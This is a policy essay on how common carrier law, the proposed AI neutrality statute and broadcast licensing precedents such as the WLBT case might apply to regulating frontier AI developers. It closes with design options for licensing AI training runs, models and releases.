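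Judge Wilkey wrote in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (*NARUC v. FCC*, 1976) that a common carrier is a business that holds itself out to serve everyone who can use its service. A court first asks whether a law compels the business to do so and, if none does, whether it does so in practice. A carrier may still turn people away if it is full or does not normally accept their kind of business. But a company is not a common carrier if it makes "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal." The court accepted that the radio companies in the case were private because they would probably sign long contracts with a few customers, chosen for their compatibility with existing users.

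AI developers sell access to their models in ways that resemble both common and private carriage. Almost anyone can usually open an account, accept the standard terms and pay the listed price to connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), much as they would with a common carrier. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which is closer to private carriage.

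An AI developer could avoid carrier status under this test by vetting every customer individually, which is the conduct that access rules are supposed to prevent. An agency could not solve this by declaring the developer a carrier. Wilkey rejected the idea that the FCC could confer or withhold carrier status to suit its goals, because the status depends on what a company does.

A legislature has more freedom and can act without first finding a monopoly. Wilkey gave the example of trucking, a relatively competitive industry that Congress put under entry and price controls in 1935. Competition among AI developers weakens the argument for setting their prices, but it does not rule out a duty to deal fairly.

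### From railroads to telephones

Congress first wrote carrier duties into federal law in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, after years of complaints about railroads' secret rebates to favored shippers. The Act required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, and prohibited them from charging one shipper more than another for the same service under similar conditions. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the commission could not set maximum rates until Congress gave it that power in 1906.

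The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 extended these duties to interstate telegraph and telephone companies. It allowed them to sort messages into classes, such as day, night, press and government, and to charge each class a different price. The commission was preoccupied with railroads and made little use of its new powers.

In 1934 Congress transferred the regulation of communications carriers to the new FCC. Title II of the Communications Act requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges, and bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Anyone can file a complaint with the FCC, and an injured customer can sue for damages. O'Riordan's *An Examination of the Application of Common Carrier Regulation* explains that economies of scale in early communications left no room for competition, so regulation had to hold down rates and prevent discrimination instead.

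Courts later developed a three-step test for discrimination claims under the Act. They ask whether two services are alike, whether the carrier treats the customers differently, and whether the difference is reasonable. The carrier has to justify the difference, and competition can help it do so. In 2003 the appeals court in Washington let a cellular company give discounts to customers who haggled, partly because other customers could switch to a competitor.

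### Permission to build and permission to stop

Section 214 of the Communications Act (*47 USC 214*) goes beyond fair dealing by barring a carrier from building a new line until the FCC certifies that the "present or future public convenience and necessity" requires it. Electricity companies need the same kind of certificate to build a power plant.

Congress has since weakened the building requirement. A 1996 law, recorded in the historical notes of the U.S. Code, required the FCC to let carriers extend their lines without a certificate, and the FCC has given domestic carriers blanket permission to build. A carrier also needs the FCC's approval to discontinue, reduce or impair a service. This second requirement, which dates in its present form from 1943, is still important.

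That approval has become easier to get. In March 2026, the FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) made approval of every application to end a service automatic after 31 days unless the agency steps in. The order also overrides conflicting state rules. AT&T wants to end copper telephone service at more than 184,000 locations in California, but the state has stricter standards for what can replace it. Its utility commission is less willing than the FCC to accept mobile coverage as an adequate substitute for a landline. *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC overrode those standards on November 20, and *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order* (Neenan, 2026) reported ten days later that the state was suing.

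AI developers regularly retire old models, and no law requires them to get permission first. A rule like section 214 would give a business that had built its product around a model time to object or switch to another model. The FCC's separate rules for services that stop in an emergency are a precedent for the emergency exception that dangerous models would require.

### The line between carrying and computing

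By the 1960s companies were selling computing over telephone lines, and telephone companies wanted to sell it too. The FCC responded with a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first decision, in 1971, let large telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate company, so that they could not use their control of the lines to favor their own computing business. The second, in 1980, distinguished "basic" service, which moves a customer's information from one place to another, from "enhanced" service, which does something more with it, and applied Title II only to basic service.

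The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it, and its provider is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information," and the FCC may not treat it as common carriage.

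The long dispute over net neutrality was about whether broadband was an information service or a telecommunications service. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. The FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost twenty years, then reclassified it as telecommunications in 2015 so that it could impose such rules. It restored the information service classification in 2018 and returned to telecommunications in 2024. The appeals court in Washington upheld the contradictory 2015 and 2018 orders because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024.

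The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, then struck down the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The judges interpreted the statute independently and focused on the phrase "offering of a capability". They held that broadband is an information service because it gives customers the ability to retrieve information that others have stored, even if the broadband company doesn't generate or process anything itself. The FCC objected that the same logic would cover telephone calls. The judges answered that a telephone company merely transmits what a speaker creates, whereas a broadband customer interacts with data stored on a computer.

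The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. That August, the public interest groups that had defended the rules decided not to go to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" (Law360, *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) suggests that the decision may be the final court ruling on the issue after twenty years. State laws survive, and Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?* lists net neutrality laws in California, Washington, Oregon and Vermont. Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025) finds that state laws influence what providers do nationwide. California has accepted $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but maintains that it can keep enforcing its net neutrality law, according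 to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

A language model generates, transforms and processes information, so it fits the definition of an information service far more easily than broadband does. Even the FCC's 2024 order, which took the narrower view of that category, included machine learning in it, and the Sixth Circuit noted that everyone agreed. It is therefore fairly clear that the FCC can't make AI developers common carriers under Title II. Congress would have to pass a new law, and it would be wise to name AI models in it rather than leave an agency to decide how to classify them.

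### The AI neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January, contains a draft of such a law. The report starts from a conflict of interest. Developers sell access to their models to companies that build applications, such as legal research tools and coding assistants, but they also sell their own applications and invest in other companies' applications. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has a stake in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give Harvey better service than Harvey's competitors, and Ramzanali and Rajan find no law that would stop it from doing so.

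Skeptics reply that no developer stays ahead long enough to exploit its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that there can be a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another has the best model for a few months. An application company that loses access to the best model during those months could lose its market permanently. This is plausible for products such as coding assistants, where customers quickly notice which tool has the better model, but less so for products that work well enough with last year's model.

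The central clause of the draft borrows from the discrimination ban in Title II. A provider could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed, reliability or the versions of a model it makes available. Companies that the provider owns, invests in or has a partnership with would count as customers too, so it could not reserve better terms for them. The draft also bans several specific practices:

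- bundling a model with an unrelated product
- favoring affiliates when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it

Providers would have to publish their prices, policies on refusing service and rules about who gets priority. They could still sell faster or more expensive tiers, as long as the tiers were not unjustly discriminatory.

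The proposal is narrower than common carriage because it bans discrimination but does not impose a duty to provide service on request. A developer could arguably comply by closing its API to all outside customers and selling only finished applications, since it would then have no API customers to treat unequally. A strict law might encourage developers to close their APIs in this way.

In another respect the draft is very broad. It sets no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model loosely enough to include a small company's spam filter. Ramzanali and Rajan present the text as a starting point and leave enforcement open. They suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties.

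They also consider three ways to get neutrality without a new statute. The FTC could write a rule under its power over unfair competition, but opponents would certainly sue. Courts could order neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases, one developer at a time. Developers could also adopt it voluntarily, though they have little reason to unless they fear legislation.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

The main case study concerns Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant ran on other companies' models. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. Early in May the press reported that the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the startup's access to a group of Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left for competing products.

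Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Ramzanali and Rajan point to a further motive, since Anthropic's own coding assistant, Claude Code, competes with Windsurf. They do not show that this motive drove the decision.

OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf was worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. Windsurf later offered Claude models again. In January 2026, according to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a competing developer, through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was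 itself a customer of Anthropic.

Anthropic has a reasonable defense. Companies normally choose their customers, and American antitrust law rarely makes them help a competitor. The Supreme Court warned in 2004 that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing. A competitor with access can study a model's strengths and use its answers to train its own model. Anthropic had limited computing power, and capacity given to a company that OpenAI was expected to buy would have been unavailable to customers likely to stay. Windsurf also had other suppliers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* concedes that some people might see the refusal to help OpenAI as normal and perhaps even healthy competition.

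Part of this defense would fail under carrier law. A railroad may not refuse freight on the ground that a competitor owns it. In 1911 the Supreme Court considered a railroad that wanted to deny the lower carload rate to forwarding agents, who combined many owners' goods into full carloads. The railroad objected that the agents did not own the goods, and the Court ruled that it could not base the rate on ownership. Cursor resembles a forwarding agent, with xAI as one of the owners.

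The argument about capacity is stronger, since even a common carrier may turn customers away when it is full, though it must ration fairly. When railroads ran short of coal cars, regulators made them divide the cars among the mines and include the cars used for the railroads' own fuel in the count. If the same rule applied to Anthropic, regulators would check whether Claude Code had to give up computing power in the same proportion as outside coding tools.

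Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented the cutoff. That depends on whether a startup about to join a developer's main competitor is "similarly situated" to other startups. The draft does not define the phrase, but such a startup would probably qualify under the railroad precedents. Anthropic could argue, however, that a competitor can learn far more from a model than from a freight car.

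The case is weaker as evidence of lasting harm. Windsurf lost some users but kept operating, and the OpenAI deal failed for other reasons. The clearest unfairness was the five days' notice, which left customers almost no time to adjust. A duty modeled on section 214 to give several months' notice would fix that and burden developers much less, but the draft does not include one.

### A customer who wants help with a weapon

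A developer with a common carrier's duty to serve all comers could still refuse to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, and close the user's account. Carriers have never had to accept every customer, and the *NARUC* test lets them decline business of a type they don't normally accept. A developer that refuses everyone who asks for such help is also treating similar customers alike.

Telephone companies could serve everyone alike because they had no need to know what callers said, but an AI developer has to examine a request before refusing it. An AI access law would therefore have to permit some screening of content, and developers will make mistakes when they screen. For example, a vaccine researcher may ask nearly the same question as a would-be attacker. A fair system would let researchers who are wrongly blocked regain access by proving who they are, on terms that every qualified laboratory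 could meet.

Ramzanali and Rajan's report calls for exceptions that would let providers restrict unlawful activity and misuse that creates security risks. But its sample text does not clearly allow them to refuse service. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", which excuses companies from taking precautions. Even a corrected version would cover too little, because a curious person with no criminal purpose can ask for something that nobody should publish. The exception should depend on how dangerous the help would be, regardless of what the customer intends.

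Railroad law also shows how a duty to serve can take safety decisions away from the company. In 1979 a federal appeals court held that railroads had to carry radioactive material that met federal safety standards, even if the railroads considered it too dangerous. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, told Union Pacific to quote rates for long shipments of chlorine, a poisonous gas. The railroad had argued that the customers could get chlorine from nearer suppliers and that the trips exposed cities to needless risk. The board left the question of safety to the agencies responsible for it.

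If Congress imposed a full duty to serve on AI developers and a safety agency set minimum standards, a court could reason in the same way. A developer might then have to serve a customer who met the agency's standards but not the developer's own stricter ones. Some people would welcome this because it moves the decision from a company to a public body, but it would be a bad result if the official standards were weak or out of date. Congress could avoid it by letting developers keep stricter rules if they publish them and apply them to everyone.

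### A model released to selected partners

Developers sometimes give a new model to a few organizations first, as OpenAI did in its limited release of GPT-5.6. Suppose a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If the companies that maintain operating systems and banking software get it two months early, they can repair their products before attackers have the same tool. A law requiring equal access from the first day would eliminate this protection.

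Under the *NARUC* test, choosing partners one at a time is private dealing, so the common law would not impose carrier duties on the developer. The neutrality draft would apply, because it lists "version availability" among the things a provider may not distribute unjustly. The outcome would again depend on who is similarly situated. A company that maintains an operating system used by a billion people differs from an ordinary customer in a way that matters for safety, but the developer's investment in one of two antivirus makers would not by itself create such a difference between them.

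A staged release can therefore be compatible with a ban on unjust discrimination. The developer would have to state its criteria in advance, tie them to the danger, and admit anyone who met them, up to the number it could safely supervise. It would also have to end the restriction when the reason for it ended. Enforcing these conditions is harder, because two months is a short time for an agency to investigate an excluded company's complaint, and a later victory would not give the company back its lost head start. The law would need to provide a quick appeal or require a regulator to review the criteria before the release.

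### Whether a model's answers are the company's speech

The First Amendment limits how far American governments can make private companies carry speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Texas law prohibited the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority also said that a platform that compiles a feed according to its own standards is engaged in expression, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of opinions.

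An AI developer can argue that its position is stronger than a platform's, because a platform arranges other people's posts, while a model composes new text and is trained to follow standards the developer chose. Communications law supports this argument. In 1979 the Supreme Court described a common carrier as a business whose customers transmit messages "of their own design and choosing". Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion does not design the answer, even though they choose the question.

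There are good arguments on the other side. Nobody at the company writes or reads most answers, and users can obtain statements that the company would reject. The *Moody* majority expressly left open the case of an algorithm that merely gives users what they seem to want. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

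Whether a common carrier duty survives a free speech challenge depends largely on what it covers. A rule that Anthropic must sell Claude to two coding companies on the same terms would likely survive, because it regulates a sale and does not change what Claude produces. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld net neutrality rules against such a challenge because broadband companies transmit other people's speech. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, disagreed and argued that the government must at least show that the companies have market power. He is now on the Supreme Court, so Congress would be wise to collect evidence of AI developers' market power before it passes an AI access law.

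A rule that a model must answer every lawful question, or must treat all political opinions equally, would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it would dictate the content of the answers. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites with a message the designer rejected, even though the business was open to the public. Forcing a model to help with weapons would raise the same problem, so developers would have a second defense if an access law had no proper safety exception.

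### No vote on what gets built

A neutrality law would limit developers' discretion and give their customers a right to equal treatment. A startup that lost access could demand a reason, and the developer's preference for its own product would not be enough. Thousands of businesses might benefit from this limit on private power.

Like price regulation, the draft law would not cover training runs or internal use, because neither involves a customer who could claim unequal access. It also lets the developer decide whether to release a model. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's power to discriminate, although Ramzanali and Rajan note that license terms could still favor some users.

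The draft also has no counterpart to the building certificate in section 214, the one part of carrier law that required regulators to decide whether a project should exist. Congress could add one, but the certificate depended on whether customers needed a telephone line, and that test would be a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

An AI neutrality statute would do well on some of the six tests for a public mandate. An elected legislature would have set the rule, and courts could presumably review how an agency applied it. But the parties with grounds to complain would mostly be companies that buy access. A developer would meet its duty by selling to everyone at the same price, even if the model was dangerous. A nurse who feared losing work to the model, or a town worried about an attack on its water supply, would therefore have no claim.

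## Broadcast licensing and the public interest standard

Broadcasting law gives the general public the kind of claim that carrier law gives only to customers. Since 1966, American viewers and listeners have been able to contest a station's license even if they do no business with it.

### Why Congress licensed radio

A 1912 law required radio stations to hold a license, but the Commerce Department had to issue one to almost anyone who applied. In 1926 a court ruled that the department also could not restrict stations to particular frequencies or hours. About 200 new stations started within months, and existing ones changed frequency or raised their power. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the result as chaos, in which listeners could not count on hearing any station clearly.

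The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission and allowed it to grant a license only if doing so would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". A broadcast license could last no more than three years and did not give the station ownership of its frequency. The Communications Act of 1934 moved these powers to the FCC, kept the standard, and specified that broadcasters are not common carriers. A station could therefore turn speakers away, but it still owed a duty to its whole audience.

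### What "public interest" came to mean

Congress borrowed the phrase from utility law but did not explain what it meant for radio programs, so the commission worked that out case by case. In 1929 it said the public interest required "ample play for the free and fair competition of opposing views". Around the same time it refused to renew the license of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who diagnosed listeners on the air from their letters and prescribed his own medicines. It also denied renewal to Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who used his station to attack Catholics, Jews and city officials. The courts upheld both refusals.

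The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programs. The commission maintained that it never approved a program in advance and only reviewed a station's record when the license came up for renewal. But the risk of losing the license might have influenced a station owner's choice of programs almost as much as advance approval would have.

In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld this broad reading. The FCC had decided to refuse licenses to stations whose contracts gave a network too much control over their schedules. NBC argued that the FCC could only prevent interference, and that "public interest" was too vague to be a legal standard. Justice Felix Frankfurter rejected both arguments for a 5–2 majority. Someone had to decide who would use the frequencies, he reasoned, and Congress had given the FCC that job. He added that the case would be different if the FCC chose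 among applicants by their political, economic or social views. The same rules led NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC.

*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) tested the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried a fifteen-minute attack on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Supreme Court upheld the order. It reasoned that frequencies are scarce and the government denies them to most people who want them, so the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of the broadcaster.

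### The life of a license

A company that wants to start a station applies to the FCC, and others may want the same frequency. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the FCC had approved a new station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, without a hearing. It then scheduled a hearing on a request by a station in nearby Muskegon to move to the same frequency. The second hearing would have been pointless because the two stations could not share the frequency. The Supreme Court held that when two applications exclude each other, the FCC must hear both before it grants either.

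The FCC chose between rival applicants for a broadcast license by holding comparative hearings, in which the applicants called witnesses and cross-examined each other before an FCC examiner. From 1965 the FCC gave most weight to whether the owners controlled other media and whether they would run the station themselves. The hearings often took years, and in 1997 Congress told the FCC to auction most new commercial licenses instead.

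A license runs for a fixed term, originally up to three years and now up to eight. Before it expires, the station must apply for renewal and tell its audience about the application, in FCC wording that describes the station as a "public trustee". Opponents then have until about a month before the license expires to file a petition to deny. If the petition raises a substantial question of fact, the FCC must hold a hearing. It can renew the license, refuse, or grant a shorter term with conditions.

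The FCC can also revoke a license mid-term, but then it bears the burden of proof, whereas in a renewal hearing the station does. A fixed term therefore lets a regulator require a company to justify itself without first proving that the company did something wrong.

### WLBT

WLBT was the NBC affiliate in Jackson, Mississippi, and nearly 45% of the people in its main service area were Black. *Changing Channels* (Mills, 2004) reports that the station employed no Black people and broadcast Sunday services only from a white church. In 1962 its manager, Fred Beard, argued on the air against admitting James Meredith as the University of Mississippi's first Black student.

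Complaints about the station went back to 1955. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), viewers alleged that the station had cut off a network program on race relations while an NAACP lawyer was speaking and had put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". The FCC treated the early complaints as isolated lapses and renewed the license in 1958.

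Everett Parker, a minister who ran the United Church of Christ's communication office, organized the challenge in 1964. He trained a group of white residents to monitor the station's programs for about a week. His office, a local congregation and two Black civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and R.L.T. Smith, then petitioned the FCC to deny renewal. At the time, the FCC let outsiders take part in a case only if they had an economic stake or complained of electrical interference. It voted 4–2 to dismiss the petition without a hearing, but it renewed the license for only one year and ordered the station to end its discriminatory programming. It reasoned that Jackson urgently needed a well-run station during the racial crisis.

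The petitioners appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and won in March 1966. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC might never learn of a station's failings without hearing from its audience. The court held that viewers' representatives could contest a license renewal and ordered the FCC to hold a hearing.

The FCC held the hearing in Jackson in May 1967. By then the station had fired Beard, hired Black announcers and retained a law firm whose partners included a former FCC chairman. The examiner treated the viewers as plaintiffs who had to prove their charges, and called their monitoring study "worthless". In 1968 the FCC voted 5–2 to renew the license for a full three years.

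In his second opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), Burger accused the examiner of "a curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee". He said that the station should have had to prove that it deserved renewal, and that the FCC should have treated the viewers as allies who had done its monitoring for free. He found the record "beyond repair", canceled the license and told the FCC to invite new applicants.

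A nonprofit group with an integrated board took over the station in 1971 while the FCC chose a permanent owner. The group hired William Dilday, the first Black station manager in the country, and the station later won a Peabody award for exposing a state legislator's conflicts of interest. Five groups competed for the permanent license until legal costs led them to merge. The merged company, which was majority Black-owned, received the license in December 1979, with Aaron Henry chairing its board.

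The case is the best example of the public using a license to put pressure on a company. Mills reports that citizens' groups across the country later challenged other stations and negotiated fairer hiring. But the license changed hands only because a national church could pay for years of litigation and a court overruled the FCC twice. The FCC's sympathy for the station also fits the theory that agencies come to favor the companies they regulate. Beard saw it differently, saying, "We were tried, found innocent and lost the station."

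### How seldom the FCC refused

Researchers have counted about 140 licenses that the FCC revoked or refused to renew between 1934 and 1978, or roughly three a year. By the 1970s more than 8,000 stations had to renew every three years, so well under 1% of them lost their licenses. Most of those that did had lied to the FCC or broken ownership or technical rules, and few lost their licenses because of their programs.

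The FCC usually approved renewals in bulk. In December 1972, its staff renewed the licenses of stations across North and South Carolina, including 297 AM radio stations. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had also voted against WLBT, objected in *Dissent to North Carolina-South Carolina Broadcast License Renewals* (1972) that several of the stations planned to broadcast very little news or public affairs.

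Later petitions about program quality failed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC recognizes ‘widest latitude’ for independence of news* (1998) reports that the FCC dismissed challenges in 1998 to four Denver stations over violence in their evening news. TV Technology's *FCC Denies Second Petition Against License Renewals* describes a similar failure in Chicago and Milwaukee, where two groups opposed 19 renewals on the grounds that the stations had given too little coverage to state and local races in the 2004 election. The FCC found no evidence of bad faith. These decisions are defensible because having the government judge the quality of the evening news would be worse than having bad news programs. But they also mean that the right to contest a renewal has little practical value without proof of serious misconduct.

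Rival applicants were a greater threat to station owners than viewers were. In 1969 the FCC took Boston's channel 5 away from WHDH, a company owned by a local newspaper, and gave it to a competitor, although the FCC's examiner had recommended renewal. WHDH's history was unusual because its president had privately lobbied the FCC's chairman while the original application was pending, but the decision alarmed the whole industry. The *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal* describes a 1969 Senate bill that would have stopped the FCC from considering any rival until it had refused to renew the existing owner's license. The FCC adopted a milder policy in 1970, which a court struck down the next year.

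Congress passed what the industry wanted in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC must now renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse, and it may not consider whether another applicant would do better. Supporters reasonably argued that comparative hearings were slow and expensive, that some rivals filed mainly to be paid to withdraw, and that owners invest more when they expect to keep a station. But an adequate station no longer risks losing its license to a better applicant, and the Act also lengthened license terms to eight years, so the public gets fewer chances to object.

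### Coase's criticism

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the case for licensing in a 1959 article about the FCC. He pointed out that land, labor and steel are scarce too, yet nobody thinks a federal commission must decide who gets them. In his view, stations had interfered with each other in 1926 because nobody owned the frequencies. He proposed that the government define rights to frequencies and sell them to the highest bidders. Broadcasters would then get frequencies by paying for them instead of through comparative hearings, and the Treasury would collect money that Congress was giving away to broadcasters. One commissioner asked Coase whether the idea was a joke when he presented it to the FCC.

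Ronald Coase's proposal to auction spectrum was once treated as a joke, but Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and they have since raised well over $200 billion, mostly from mobile phone companies. Coase was right that scarcity alone doesn't require a regulator to choose who gets a license.

However, an auction decides who gets a frequency without settling what the winner owes the audience. If WLBT had bought its channel, it could have treated Black viewers the same way, and they would have had no renewal to contest. *Freedom and Responsibility in Broadcasting* (Coons, 1961) records a debate over this question in which some participants wanted the market alone to determine what stations broadcast, while others compared broadcasters to public utilities and wanted firm government control.

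### Political pressure

A vague standard also lets officials punish broadcasters whose programs they dislike. In a speech reported by Christianity Today (1965), FCC Commissioner Lee Loevinger complained that the agency was judging whether stations broadcast the right amount and kind of religion. In 1972 President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing the licenses of its television stations. Rivals, some with ties to Nixon, soon challenged the licenses of the Post's two Florida stations, though nobody proved that the White House had arranged the challenges.

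The pressure became much more open after Brendan Carr, a Trump appointee, became chairman of the FCC in January 2025. That month he revived complaints about how ABC, CBS and NBC had treated the presidential candidates. In September 2025 he criticized remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC late-night host, about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Two large owners of local stations, one of which needed FCC approval for a merger, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it for several days. The FCC had issued no order that ABC could appeal.

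In April 2026 the FCC ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal years early. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reports that no major broadcaster had received such a demand in 50 years. The order came a day after the president and his wife publicly called on ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel.

Carr gave a different reason for the FCC's actions against ABC. The FCC said the network had failed to hand over documents for an investigation of its diversity practices. Carr also defended the public interest standard. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) quotes him as saying that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people", under which they use valuable airwaves for free and must serve the public interest in return. Most of the FCC's critics would accept that description of the law, but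 they object to his use of it against one company.

ABC asked its viewers for support, and by late July the stations' communities had sent in more than 140,000 comments on their behalf (Patton, *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review*, 2026). The review continued anyway. ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued, and on November 25 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review. She found that losing a license is an "existential" penalty, so even an early review could frighten an ordinary broadcaster out of speaking freely (Inquisitr, *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, but she thought ABC was likely to win and called the matter "not a close case" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal judge blocks FCC from threatening ABC*, 2026).

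ABC could afford to fight for seven months, but a small station owner might have dropped a program instead, and the dispute would never have reached a court.

### What carries over to AI

Spectrum scarcity has no clear equivalent in AI. Chips and electricity are in short supply, but companies can buy or build more of both, and one developer's model does not interfere with another's. This matters in court because the Supreme Court relied on scarcity in *Red Lion* to let the government regulate broadcasters' speech more than other people's. The Court has since declined to extend that reasoning to newspapers, cable television or the internet, and would probably not extend it to chatbots.

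A license for AI developers would instead need to be justified by danger, as licenses for nuclear reactors are. Coase's criticism is weaker against this justification. He accepted in 1960 that direct regulation can work better than private bargaining when a harm such as smoke affects many people, and an attack aided by a model could affect millions.

Fixed license terms carry over well to AI. A developer whose license expires must present evidence to renew it, and the regulator can refuse without proving a violation. The term would have to be much shorter than a broadcaster's, since most models stay at the frontier for less than three years.

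The public right to contest a renewal also carries over to AI, though challengers would have a harder time gathering evidence. Parker's volunteers needed only a television set to monitor WLBT. Outsiders can test a released model in a similar way, but they have no access to internal models or to a company's own safety results. A right to petition would therefore require mandatory disclosure, and probably funding for challengers who, unlike Parker, have no national church supporting them. The fear that such a right would flood an agency with petitions looks exaggerated. In 1969 Burger noted that nobody else had tried to join the WLBT case after the court opened it to the public, which he attributed to the cost.

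Jackson's viewers kept their channel when WLBT lost its license, because someone else could run the transmitter. If a regulator refused to renew an AI developer's license, businesses that depend on the developer's model would also want service to continue. An interim operator would need the model's weights, a great deal of computing power and engineers who understood the system. Even then, keeping the model running would make sense only if the problem was with the company and the model itself was safe.

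The hardest choice is how broad to make the standard. A vague standard would give officials the same leverage over a model's political answers that the FCC has tried to use on ABC. But a vague standard also helped the viewers in Jackson, because the Communications Act did not list racial discrimination in programming as a ground for refusing a license. For AI, Congress could name the dangers that justify refusal, bar the regulator from considering political viewpoint, and let anyone petition to add unforeseen dangers.

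## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

A license requires an applicant to show a public body why it should be allowed to do something before it acts. No U.S. federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. Politicians and AI companies have proposed many kinds of oversight since 2023, but most of these proposals would not require a license.

### How prior approval differs from other oversight

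Registration lets a government know who is carrying out an activity. The European Union, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken or will take more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer does not have to wait for permission. Disclosure rules require a company to publish information, such as test results, and leave readers to decide how to respond. An auditor checks a company against a standard, which the company may have written itself. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, if the victims can prove their case and the company can still pay.

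A government can also give itself the power to stop a model, which is easy to confuse with licensing. Under such a power, the developer can release the model unless officials act, whereas a licensing law prohibits release until they approve it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would create a registration requirement that resembles a license. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement would contain only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the bill gives the official who receives it no grounds for rejecting it, so a developer that filed it and paid the fee could go ahead.

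### Choices in designing a license

A license can apply to the company, the training run, the model or the release. A company license works like a bank charter and covers everything the holder does, including internal use. But a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. A regulator would also hesitate to revoke the company's license, because that would shut down every product it sells.

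A license for a training run applies before the developer has spent most of the money and before the danger exists. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do at that stage, so the regulator would have to judge the plan, including how the developer will protect the weights, when it will pause for tests, and which results would make it abandon the run.

A model license lets the regulator test the finished system before staff or customers use it. Because developers keep changing their models, the law has to define how much change requires a new license. A release license covers a model together with its safeguards and intended users. It could allow vetted hospital researchers to use a model while prohibiting its release as a public download, but it would not cover the developer's internal use.

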